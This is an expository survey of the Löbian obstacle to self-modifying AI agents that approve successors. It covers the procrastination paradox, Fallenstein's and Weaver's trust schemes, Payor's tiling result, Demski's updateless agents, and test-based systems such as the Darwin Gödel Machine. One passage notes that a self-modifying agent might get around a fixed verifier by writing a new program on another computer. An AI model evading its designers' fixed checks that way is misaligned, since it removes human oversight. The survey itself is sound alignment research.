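Now suppose the suggester proposes a rewrite. The successor would have a better fallback policy, a new suggester, and a verifier that checks proofs in a theory T′. Tomorrow will be quiet with probability 0.5 and busy with probability 0.45. With probability 0.05 the successor breaks down and earns nothing. The new fallback earns 0.6 on a quiet day and 0.5 on a busy one, so a successor that always used it would be worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.525, compared with 0.5 for the old fallback.

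But the successor will depart from its fallback whenever its own verifier accepts a suggestion, and the agent doesn't know what the new suggester will come up with. It has to prove that these departures do no harm. The proof that Fallenstein and Soares give goes as follows:

1. The value of the rewrite is the average value of whatever the successor does after each possible observation, with breakdowns included.
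2. If the successor always took its fallback action, this average would be at least as high as the value of the old fallback.
3. After any observation, the successor either takes its fallback action or takes an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
4. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the successor's fallback action, then it is.
5. So after any observation, the successor's action is at least as good as its fallback action.
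6. So the rewrite is at least as good as the old fallback.

Line 6 is the theorem that the agent's verifier requires. Lines 1 and 2 describe the environment, and the agent can establish line 3 by reading the successor's code. Line 4 is the trust step, the claim that whatever the successor proves about its actions is true.

We used the same step a moment ago to show that the design never does worse than its fallback, and we could do so because we assumed that T is sound. But the agent believes only what T proves. If the successor keeps its parent's theory, so that T′ is T, then T has to prove line 4 about itself.

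### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb's theorem limits when a theory T can endorse its own proofs. For any sentence S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. As Weaver (2013) notes in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, a consistent theory can prove this implication only when it can also prove S. Endorsing its own proofs of S therefore adds nothing to what T can prove.

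If S is "12 is even", T proves S, so it also proves the implication "if T proves S, then S". If S is "0 = 1", the implication is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows as a special case of Löb's theorem.

To derive the theorem, we assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that T proves equivalent to "if T proves D, then S".

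1. Suppose T proves D. Then T proves "if T proves D, then S". T also proves that it proves D, since it can confirm any finished proof. Combining these two, T proves S.
2. That reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside T. So T proves "if T proves D, then T proves S".
3. By our assumption, T proves "if T proves S, then S". So T proves "if T proves D, then S".
4. The sentence that T has just proved is equivalent to D, so T proves D.
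5. T can confirm this proof as well, so it proves that it proves D. With the result of line 3, T proves S.

The derivation never uses the truth of S, so it also works when S is false. In that case, the assumption has made T unsound.

### Adding the trust step as an axiom

We could still write the trust step into the theory. Fallenstein and Soares explain that the diagonal lemma gives a theory T that extends ZFC and contains, for every property φ, the axiom "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". There are finitely many observations and actions here, so we can code them as numbers and use the axiom for line 4. This completes the proof, and the agent approves its successor.

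By Löb's theorem, however, T then proves φ(n) for every property φ and every n. Let φ be the property of being at least as good as the successor's fallback action. T proves that every action has this property after every observation, which would make the new fallback "the worst of all possible policies". The same argument applies to the reverse inequality, so T also proves that the fallback is the best policy, and it proves 0 = 1 as well. A verifier that uses T will therefore accept any action from the untrusted suggester if the suggester finds the right proof.

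A narrower axiom does not avoid this. Suppose the successor could burn the stock on a quiet day, which is worth 0, while the fallback is worth 0.6. Let T be the theory we get by adding only this axiom: "if T proves that burning the stock is at least as good as the fallback, then it is". By Löb's theorem, T proves that burning the stock is at least as good as the fallback. If T can also calculate the two values, it is inconsistent.

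If T is plain ZFC, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent, it doesn't prove these things. But it doesn't prove line 4 either, so the argument stops at line 3, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

### What the obstacle does and does not rule out

This does not mean that the successor is bad. If ZFC is sound and the figures in the example are right, the rewrite is worth at least 0.525, whatever the new suggester proposes.

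T can still sometimes prove the successor good. Suppose the new suggester halts on every observation. The agent can then run the successor in advance on both possible observations, a quiet day and a busy day. On the quiet day, say, the successor accepts a proof in T that sorting by aisle is at least as good as its fallback. The agent also uses T, so it can copy this proof into its own. On the busy day, the suggester returns an error and the successor uses its fallback. These two cases establish line 5 without line 4, and the target theorem follows. Fallenstein and Soares write that an agent using ZFC "is not able to rewrite itself", which is too strong for their own model, where the number of possible observations is always finite.

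Löb's theorem blocks the general argument that the successor's actions are good because it acts only on proofs in T. To conclude that the actions are good, the agent has to know what the proofs are. This is a considerable loss for an agent that wants a successor because it will find things the agent hasn't found.

### Agents that build similar agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, which in turn approve others, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to formalize such an agent in logic leads to the Löbian obstacle. According to Yudkowsky's announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped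 refine the work substantially at a November 2012 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Yudkowsky argues for asking such an agent for proofs, rather than having it test its successors, because risk accumulates if every rewrite carries its own independent chance of disaster. At 1% per rewrite, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 rewrites is about 63%. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, further rewrites add no risk of this kind. He expects the early rewrites to take place inside a computer chip, which is suitable for proofs because it is highly deterministic. He concedes that first-order logic, the formal language of the paper, describes most other environments poorly.

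Weaver adapts several examples from the paper, in which a machine is allowed to perform some action once it has proved a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant announces that it has proved A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in this theory. It still isn't allowed to act, because it has learned only that A is provable, and it can't infer A from that. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

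### Why not inspect everything the successor does?

To copy the successor's proofs into its own, the agent would have to run the successor in advance on every possible observation. This is easy with two possible observations, but 20 sensors that each report yes or no give over a million. If the successor thinks for an hour about each, running it on all of them takes about 120 years. An agent that could do this would have little need of the successor, since it would already have done the successor's thinking. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, want an agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even when those versions are far more intelligent than the agent, which rules out working through their decisions one at a time.

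The parent could instead stay in charge and check each proof as it arrives. Checking a proof usually takes much less time than finding it, so a slow parent could make good use of a fast assistant. But the parent would then be using the new program only for suggestions, not handing over control to it. The parent also couldn't act on a proof too long for it to read. Weaver points out that a short argument may show that a proof of A exists, and even how to write it down, when the proof is astronomically long.

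The machine could instead follow a more generous rule and act on A whenever it has proved either A or "T proves A". If T is sound, this rule is safe, and Weaver agrees that it handles both the assistant and the very long proof. It would even let our agent approve the successor described above, provided T can show that the new suggester always halts. For each of the finitely many observations, T can show that a proof of the successor's good behaviour exists, without finding that proof. T therefore proves "T proves line 6", so the generous rule lets the agent act on line 6.

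But this successor follows the older, stricter rule, so parent and successor no longer reason alike. If the successor follows the generous rule too, it may act on a proof that a proof exists. The parent can then show only that T proves that T proves line 6, which is one step further than its rule allows. Allowing any number of such steps doesn't help, because the parent could show that the successor will act after some number of steps but could not name the number, so it would have no sentence that its rule accepts. In a simple case that Weaver describes, the machine proves "A, or T proves A" but cannot determine which is true.

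He also considers sentences about infinitely many cases, which an agent with an unlimited future would need. Suppose the machine proves that, for every n, T proves A(n). No consistent theory with enough arithmetic can always conclude from this that A(n) holds for every n. To see why, let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If n doesn't code such a proof, a finite check shows this, and T proves A(n). If n does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that it proves every A(n). If T could then conclude that A(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency.

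Ignoring the words "T proves" wherever they occur would be simpler still, but it turns some theorems into falsehoods. Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Without the words "it proves", this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1".

### Why not leave the verifier alone?

An agent that never changes its verifier still has to trust it, because keeping the same verifier is the case T′ = T. T can prove from the code that the verifier will check proofs correctly, but it cannot prove that the sentences with correct proofs are true.

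An unchanged verifier helps when it appears on both sides of the comparison, as in a Gödel machine that changes only its solver and can prove that its proof search would run identically with or without the change. Here, the old fallback is an ordinary program that approves nothing, so the verifier appears on only one side and its effect does not cancel out.

Designers can also place the verifier out of the agent's reach and justify it themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *seeking collaborators* prefers research that assumes "some 'fixed meta level' in the learning algorithm" while the rest of the system becomes very powerful. The commenter argues that the Löbian obstacle adds considerable difficulty and that useful properties may be easier to prove without it. This seems right as far as it goes, since designers can rely on T's soundness where the agent cannot. Amin's *A Rational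 Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a related arrangement in which systems that inspect and modify themselves must supply a proof with every modification, which makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system. Someone proving such properties from outside can use a stronger theory than the one in which the system checks its proofs.

The drawback is that the agent can never improve the fixed part. The designers must also make sure that the agent can't get around it, for example by writing a new program on another computer and leaving its own verifier untouched. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement suggested an AI that can change its beliefs but not its methods of thinking and deciding. The problem, as the commenter noted, is that the AI's goal makes sense only given certain beliefs.

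### Why not do without proofs?

Limits on an agent's time and memory do not alone remove the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with bounded resources. For any fixed limit on proof length, T can prove the trust step by checking whether any text up to that length is a proof of the sentence in question. If one is, T proves the sentence, and if none is, the trust step is true by default. But with a limit of 1,000 bits, there are about 2^1001 texts to check, so the agent needs a shorter argument.

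Replacing proof with probability is more promising. The parent could accept the rewrite if it were 99% confident in each of its successor's conclusions, without being certain that all of them are true. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory.

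The form of the obstacle that follows from Löb's theorem therefore applies only to agents that act solely on proofs. But an agent that gives up proofs loses some of the advantages of the suggester-verifier design. Yudkowsky remarks that separating the suggester from the verifier will not work for agents that maximize expected utility, because probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic. A valid proof stays valid whatever else we learn, so it doesn't matter who found it, but a probability can rise or fall with each new fact. An untrusted suggester could present three true facts that raise the estimated chance of success to 95% and leave out a fourth that would lower it to 10%. The verifier would have to judge whether the evidence was complete, which it cannot do by checking the argument line by line.

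Fallenstein and Soares consider formal logic a natural tool for reasoning about source code, though they accept that it is a poor one for reasoning about the physical world. They expect a self-improving system to use something like formal logic whenever it needs very high confidence in a property of a future version of itself. An agent might well use probabilities to reason about the warehouse and proofs to reason about its successor's program, and the obstacle would then still apply to the part that relies on proofs.

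Some early critics doubted that the model was worth studying. One commenter on the announcement reasoned that there might be 10^10 models of a self-improving AI that are about equally likely to resemble a real one, so work on any single model would almost certainly be irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that a definite model is useful even when it is wrong, because people can then say exactly what it fails to do. He compared the problem to chess, where describing perfect play with infinite computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, but anyone who couldn't describe perfect play would be confused about the game. He admitted that nobody can be certain the comparison holds for self-modifying agents. The paper leaves open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

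## How much trust in a successor is safe

By Löb's theorem, an agent that acts on proofs cannot safely trust every conclusion of a successor that uses the same theory. But if it trusts none of them, it usually cannot approve the successor at all, which blocks useful rewrites. Several researchers have looked for a level of trust in between. A thought experiment about a button illustrates the danger of too much trust.

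### The button that nobody presses

An agent wants a button to be pressed. Pressing it is worth 1, now or later, and never pressing it is worth 0. On every turn the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice on the next turn. The agent presses by default, unless its suggester supplies a proof in the theory T that another action is at least as good.

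Fallenstein and Soares describe the argument that the suggester could offer for waiting:

1. On the next turn, the agent will either press the button or wait.
2. If it presses, then waiting now is worth 1.
3. If it waits, it does so because T proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing.
4. If T proves this, it is true, so waiting now is worth 1 in this case too.
5. So waiting now is at least as good as pressing now.

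The verifier accepts the proof and the agent waits. Nothing has changed on the next turn, so the same proof is valid again. The agent waits on every turn, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who always plan to do their work later.

Line 4 depends on the axiom "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". Without it, the proof stops at line 3, so an agent that uses plain ZFC takes its default action and presses the button on the first turn. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the paradox.

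Endless delay is a symptom of a more general fault, so it matters even if it seems artificial. T proves that waiting is as good as pressing when waiting is worth nothing, and an agent with such a theory may approve other bad actions as well. A limit of 100 turns would help with the delay itself, because the agent could not justify waiting on the last turn. A little doubt would help too, because if the agent thought there was a 1% chance that nobody would press the button later, waiting would be worth 0.99 and pressing would be better.

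We can therefore test any proposed rule for trusting successors by checking that it lets the agent approve harmless rewrites and prevents the agent from putting off a task forever.

### Seven rewrites and no more

The simplest remedy, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed in their paper on tiling agents, gives each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the axiom that whatever T₆ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent is left with T₀ and can no longer use this argument to approve a successor.

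An ordinary program can check proofs in any of these theories. Fallenstein and Soares prove the theories consistent by assuming that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set. Mathematicians also use this assumption to prove ZFC consistent.

This rule prevents endless delay. Suppose an agent that waits hands over to a successor with the next weaker theory. The agent with T₇ may wait, and so may its next six successors, but the agent with T₀ cannot justify waiting and presses the button on the eighth turn.

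The rule does less well on harmless rewrites, because it allows only a fixed number of them, even if another would be an improvement. The designers could allow more by starting with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, or with a theory that trusts all the numbered theories, so that the agent can choose a number when it makes its first rewrite. Either choice only postpones the problem, because the agent has no way to increase its remaining strength. Yudkowsky compared that strength to a telomere, the end piece of a chromosome that gets shorter as cells divide.

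### Sequences that never run out

We could also let the indices increase, so that T₀ proves T₁ sound, T₁ proves T₂ sound, and so on without end. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013) describes a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in such a sequence extends Peano arithmetic, then all of them have only nonstandard models.

A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's theorems are true. The ordinary whole numbers are the standard model of arithmetic. Nonstandard models contain these numbers plus extra "numbers" larger than all of them.

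The button example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the agent on turn t waits if Tₜ proves that someone will press the button later, and otherwise presses it. We can then reason in Tₜ as follows. On turn t + 1, either the agent presses the button, or Tₜ₊₁ proves that someone will press it after that. In the second case, someone will press it, because Tₜ₊₁ is sound. Either way, someone presses the button after turn t. Every theory in the sequence therefore proves that someone will press the button later, so every agent waits and nobody presses it.

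All these theories prove something false about the ordinary whole numbers. They may still be consistent, because in a nonstandard model someone can press the button on an extra "turn" that comes after turns 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that no real agent ever reaches.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that are all sound, by restricting what each one can prove about the next. According to Fallenstein and Soares, Tₙ proves that if Tₙ₊₁ proves a statement of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", the statement is true, provided a program can decide whether ψ holds for any given k and ℓ. One example is "at every time ℓ, the agent has not yet destroyed the world". If such a statement is false, a single finite check can refute it. "Someone will press the button at some time" does not have this form, since no amount of waiting refutes it. The agent therefore can't conclude that someone will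 press the button from its successor's proof of that statement, so it presses the button itself.

The sequence allows any number of rewrites, provided the agent can state its goal in the permitted form. Fallenstein and Soares show how to do this for a discounted sum of utilities. Let EU(a, t) be the utility, between 0 and 1, that action a brings on turn t, and let γₜ be the weight of that turn. The weights of all turns have a finite total. The agent wants to prove that the total for a is at least as high as the total for its default action d. This is equivalent to the claim that, for all N and M,

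(total for a up to turn N) + (all the weight after turn N) ≥ (total for d up to turn M).

The left side is the highest total that a could reach, which assumes a utility of 1 on every turn after N. The right side is what d has earned by turn M. If a is worse than d, there must be some N and M for which the left side is less than the right.

For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and suppose a brings 0.4 per turn and d brings 0.6. After three turns, a has earned 0.35 and could gain at most another 0.125, for a total of 0.475. d has already earned 0.525, so this short calculation proves the claim false. If the utilities, the weights and their total are computable fractions, a program can check the inequality for any given N and M, and the claim has the form that Fallenstein's sequence requires.

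Discounting also removes the indifference behind the paradox. If the agent earns nothing until someone presses the button, it loses that turn's weight each turn it delays. Never pressing is then only slightly worse than pressing very late, because little weight remains by that point. With the original button, pressing after a million turns is still worth 1, while never pressing is worth 0. The restriction therefore suits an agent that discounts the future, but it rules out trust in a successor that has to complete a task with no deadline.

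### A number the agent cannot determine

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets parent and successor use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ to the language, which stands for some unspecified whole number. The resulting theory, T_κ, has a weakened trust axiom for every formula φ:

if κ > 0, then for every n: if T_κ proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

This axiom does not make T_κ inconsistent. If κ is 0, the axiom is vacuously true. If everything T_κ proves is true when κ is 4, then the axiom is true when κ is 5, and the same step works from any number to the next. T_κ does not prove its own consistency, because it would first have to prove that κ is greater than 0.

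The agent acts only if it can prove that nothing bad will happen for κ turns. If its successor follows the same rule, then whenever the successor acts, it has a proof that the next κ turns are safe, and by the axiom the parent can conclude that κ − 1 of them are. If the parent also proves that its own turn is safe, that makes κ safe turns, as its rule requires. The successor can approve the next program in the same way, so the proof system doesn't get weaker from one program to the next. Since T_κ is sound for every value of κ, a proof of safety for κ turns covers any number of turns.

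An ordinary program can run such an agent, because it only has to search for proofs and check them. The rule also passes the button test. To justify waiting, the agent would have to prove that someone will press the button even if κ is 0. It has no trust axiom to use in that case, so it presses the button itself. However, the agent can use this kind of trust only for goals that amount to nothing bad happening.

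Kosoy's score for programs had left the problem of self-trust unsolved, and she wanted to add parametric polymorphism to it. In her version, the agent can ask an oracle whether κ is greater than any given number and use the answer as an assumption in its proofs. The oracle always answers yes, so it is easy to build. Kosoy proved that such a program can approve an endless line of successors, though she wrote that combining polymorphism with her score raised questions she did not yet fully understand. In May 2014 she published a further "transfinite" version, which is included in *Tiling agents*, LessWrong's list of posts on the subject.

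Kosoy had goals like "do nothing unsafe" in mind. If the goal is instead to get the button pressed, her extra assumption appears to bring the paradox back. As far as the agent can prove, κ is finite and drops by one with each successor. After enough turns, the oracle should answer no to some successor, which would then be unable to justify waiting and would press the button. Waiting therefore seems harmless to the agent. But the real oracle never answers no, so every successor waits and the button is never pressed.

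### Assertible instead of true

Weaver keeps a single theory but separates what an agent may act on from what it can conclude. He adds a predicate □, where □A says that A is "assertible", meaning that a perfect justification for A exists. His axioms include that A implies □A. He leaves out the reverse, that □A implies A, because accepting it would mean endorsing all justifications at once, including those that depend on that rule itself.

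The gap between the two prevents a contradiction. Take a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by the axiom and not assertible by the equivalence, so L is false. If □L implied L, then L would not be assertible, and the equivalence would make L true, which is a contradiction. Without that implication, the argument stops at the conclusion that L is false. Weaver must also give up the law that every sentence is either true or false for sentences containing □, since that law would make 0 = 1 assertible.

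Let S be a theory of arithmetic and S□ the extended theory. Weaver proves that S□ can show that all its own theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. If S is sound, S□ never proves a false sentence A of ordinary arithmetic, nor □A, □□A or any longer chain of boxes before A. This can fail if S is only consistent. For example, if S is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, S□ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

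His rule for agents is that whenever A permits an action, □A permits it too. A machine may then act without reading the proof when its assistant reports having proved A, because S□ can turn "A is provable" into □A. The rule also covers cases where simpler rules failed. From "A, or A is provable", S□ derives □A. If S□ proves that every A(n) is provable, it derives that "A(n) holds for every n" is assertible. This works on an ordinary computer, as long as the assistant only proves theorems and the machine takes the actions.

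Delegating the actions themselves is harder, because the parent must approve whatever the successor might decide to do. Weaver introduces an infinite list of symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each 1 greater than the next. The first agent acts if it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, written as κ₁ boxes in front of the goal. The second agent needs only κ₂ boxes. Trusting the second agent's proof adds one box, and κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, so the first agent may activate the second if it can also prove that the second will act in some way. The second agent may activate a third on the same terms.

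No ordinary numbers fit this list. If κ₁ is 10, for example, then κ₁₁ is 0 and κ₁₂ would have to be −1. The axioms are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and suitable numbers exist for any finite part of the list. Weaver says such solutions have a "nonstandard flavor" and thinks this is probably unavoidable.

He does not apply the chain to the button, but it appears to fail there. If each agent activates the next when it can and presses the button otherwise, the first agent can prove that the second will do one or the other, so it may activate the second. Every later agent may activate its successor for the same reason, so nobody presses the button. The goal is then assertible κ₁ times over but false. Weaver's theorem rules this out for any ordinary number of boxes, but not for κ₁.

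### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) uses a simpler problem. From time to time, someone offers a program chocolate or shows it the code of a possible successor. The program should accept a wide range of successors, but neither it nor any later program in the line may ever refuse chocolate.

A natural design accepts a successor if the theory T proves that every line of programs starting with it will always take the chocolate. This design can't accept a copy of itself. To do so, T would have to prove that every successor the design accepts is good, which requires proving that T's own proofs about every program are correct. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that even a program that refuses chocolate always takes it, which is false.

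Payor changes the definition of "good". A program is now good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T *proves* good. The new design accepts exactly those successors that T proves good. To show that the new design is good, we need only the trivial claim that if T proves that Y is good, then T proves that Y is good. The new design accepts its own copies and everything the old design would have accepted. It also accepts the old design itself, which the old design could not do.

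Payor calls the trick brittle and points out that someone had proposed the idea 13 years earlier. The design rejects an otherwise identical program that looks for a proof that a proof exists, though that program seems just as safe. We also still have to assume from outside that T is sound, because otherwise a proof that a successor is good would give us no reason to expect it to take the chocolate. By Löb's theorem, all versions of the circular definition are provably equivalent. One commenter, after noticing this, withdrew an objection that the definition might have many solutions and that two agents with different versions would therefore not trust each other.

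Payor's trick fails if we adapt it to the button. We call a program good if it presses the button now or if T proves that its successor is good. A program that always waits and leaves itself in charge is then good if and only if T proves that it is good. By Löb's theorem, T proves that this program is good, although it will never press the button. The trick therefore works for a duty that each program must carry out when its turn comes, like taking the chocolate, but not for a job that only one of them has to do.

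Payor adapted the chocolate problem from a 2017 LessWrong post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, which solved it differently. In the post, a program X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X, where losing means refusing chocolate at some point in the line. X takes the chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If Peano arithmetic is sound, neither can any Y that X accepts, so X can't lose in two steps, and so on for any number of steps. X accepts itself, since nothing can lose in fewer steps than itself, and it also accepts every program that Peano arithmetic proves will never lose. The induction is on the number of steps to a failure, so it doesn't rule out failure by endless delay, which doesn't happen at any particular step.

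### Trust in probabilities

In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid the Löbian obstacle by replacing proof with probability. They showed that a theory can contain a symbol P for its own probabilities and know them with any finite precision. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

A theory can't contain exact information about its own probabilities without contradiction. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "P(D) < 0.5", where P(D) is the probability the theory gives D. If P(D) were below 0.5, the theory would give that fact a probability of 1, and so D as well. If P(D) were above 0.5, the theory would give D a probability of 0. So P(D) is exactly 0.5, and the theory doesn't settle whether the value is 0.5 or slightly less. A reflective oracle solves a similar problem by giving random answers.

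No program can even approximate these probabilities. They give every provable sentence 1 and every refutable sentence 0, so such a program could separate the two kinds, which is known to be impossible. Fallenstein and Soares report that the system is also open to endless delay, suffering from the procrastination paradox "in almost the same form as proof-based systems". An agent can justify waiting if it trusts its successor's reasoning enough, and near-certainty can provide that trust as well as proof can.

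Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is computable but much too slow to use. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. If these probabilities are treated as market prices, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Payor summarizes the inductor's self-trust property in a comment: given that it will later assign probability p to an event, its present probability approaches p in the long run. For example, if we tell it that in a year it will give 0.8 to "this successor halts", its probability today should be close to 0.8.

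This property concerns only the long run. Payor notes that the errors must be finite in total but can occur on any day, including the day of an important rewrite. Trusting one's later beliefs also differs from trusting one's later actions. A partial result shows that, under a restrictive condition, an agent that acts on an inductor's estimates will come to rate its own later choices at least as highly as those of any other efficient procedure. The proof assumes that the agent can assign a utility to actions it will not take, which is an unsolved problem.

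The button may be less of a problem for an agent that uses a logical inductor. If the agent waited every day, the sentence "someone will press the button" would be false, and a sound theory would not prove it. A logical inductor's probability for a sentence that the theory doesn't prove settles below 1, so waiting would eventually look worse than pressing, and the agent would press. This argument assumes that the agent judges waiting by that probability, and it sets no limit on how long the agent may take.

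### Agents that do not want to change

Under Demski and colleagues' definition, one decision-maker trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. An agent that trusts its later selves has no reason to rewrite how they decide.

Many agents would want to rewrite their own decision procedure. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of (100 − 10)/2 = $45. But once the coin has landed on heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Before the toss, that agent would want to rewrite itself so that it pays. An agent with updateless decision theory judges its actions by the beliefs it had before any observation, so it pays without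 needing the rewrite.

Demski and colleagues prove a first theorem for an updateless agent, which chooses its whole policy at once. For every policy that includes a rewrite, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. They assume that utility depends only on this behaviour, so the two policies are worth the same and the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. In the button problem, the agent will not choose the policy of always waiting, because it is worth 0. But they find the theorem unsatisfying, since a single calculation settles every choice and the agent never has to trust a later decision.

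Their second agent chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that it pressed red the first time is above 2/3, it will press red again. Such an agent would have reason to rewrite itself. The second theorem rules this out by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions looks to the agent at least as good as the one it would take. Demski and colleagues admit this is "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

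They then look for weaker assumptions and allow only rewrites that fix the agent's response to one observation. The resulting theorem, as *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* restates it, requires logical omniscience, which no real program has. A logically omniscient agent already knows every mathematical fact that follows from what it knows. The theorem needs an awkward exception to this, because the agent must know how good its later choice will be but not which action it will choose.

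*Tiling Without Omniscience* claims to replace it with a condition about learning. If the agent misjudges its later choice by at most ε, no rewrite looks better than the best alternative by more than ε. Under further assumptions, the average error goes to zero as the agent learns. Even if the proofs are correct, this is a weak guarantee for rewrites. An agent that makes a serious mistake on turns 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 in its first million turns, and its average error still goes to zero. One of those mistakes could be a rewrite that it cannot undo. To behave as well as possible, the agent must also explore, which is dangerous for the same reason.

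These theorems all show that an agent has no strict preference for rewriting itself, but not that it would recognize a better successor. Demski and colleagues also exclude the gain from a rewrite that merely makes the code faster, because they assume that only outward behaviour matters.

In *Coherent care*, Demski writes that he has many ideas for the next theorem but has found it difficult to settle on an achievable one. He also considers the need for a prior a real drawback of updateless decision theory, because it isn't clear which mathematical truths an agent should know before it has observed anything. According to *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to the research mentoring programme MATS, his current project returns to agents that update on what they see. He models human scientific progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and studies when one should trust the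 other.

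## Measuring rewrites by trial

An agent that relies on proofs, or on trust in its successor's reasoning, has to decide whether to adopt its successor before the successor has done anything. Recent self-modifying systems built on language models instead run a rewritten copy of the program on a set of test tasks and keep it if it does well. Nobody has to prove that the copy's conclusions are true, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. But a bad rewrite must do no lasting harm during its trial, and the old program must still exist afterwards. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which has a single life, cannot count on these conditions.

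A trial score is an estimate. Suppose a program solves 30 of 60 test tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of the work it will face, its measured score of 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so its true score could easily be 45% or 55%. With 500 tasks, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points.

Trials also make it easier to keep the evaluator outside the program under test, because the tasks, the results and the rule for choosing among programs can be stored in separate code that no candidate may edit.

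### Tests in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for agents that write code. Each agent is a Python program that calls a language model. The model stays fixed, and a rewrite changes only parts of the program around it, such as the tools for editing files or the procedure for retrying a failed task.

The search starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent receives a proposal for a new feature, usually based on the log of a task it failed, and builds the feature into a copy of its own code. The child first attempts 10 tasks. If it does well enough, it gets about 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to 200. The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, even if it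 scores worse than its parent.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, the score rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best SWE-bench score was only 39.0% when the first agent did all the editing, and 23.0% when the system kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had not been used to develop it, so its gains were not limited to the tasks used for selection. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

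The agents cannot edit the rules that manage the archive and choose the parents. Zhang and colleagues explicitly base those rules on the assumption that agents that score better on coding tasks are also better at rewriting themselves, since a rewrite is a coding task.

### Strong parents with weak descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, dispute this assumption. They found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. They call the capacity to produce better descendants metaproductivity. To measure it, they borrow the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, or lineage, which is an ancestor and all its descendants.

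Let T be the tree of agents so far and *a* one of the agents in it. The clade metaproductivity of *a* is

CMP(T, a) = E[ U(the agent finally chosen from the clade of a) ].

U is the share of tasks that an agent solves. The expectation E averages over the ways the search might continue if it edits *a* next and then follows its usual rules until the budget runs out. The final choice can be *a* or any of its descendants. A related quantity, global metaproductivity, allows the final choice to be any agent in the tree.

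CMP depends on both the agent and the search procedure, because a promising agent is worth little if the search neglects its children. If the search also uses CMP to decide which agents to edit, CMP depends on decisions that CMP itself guides.
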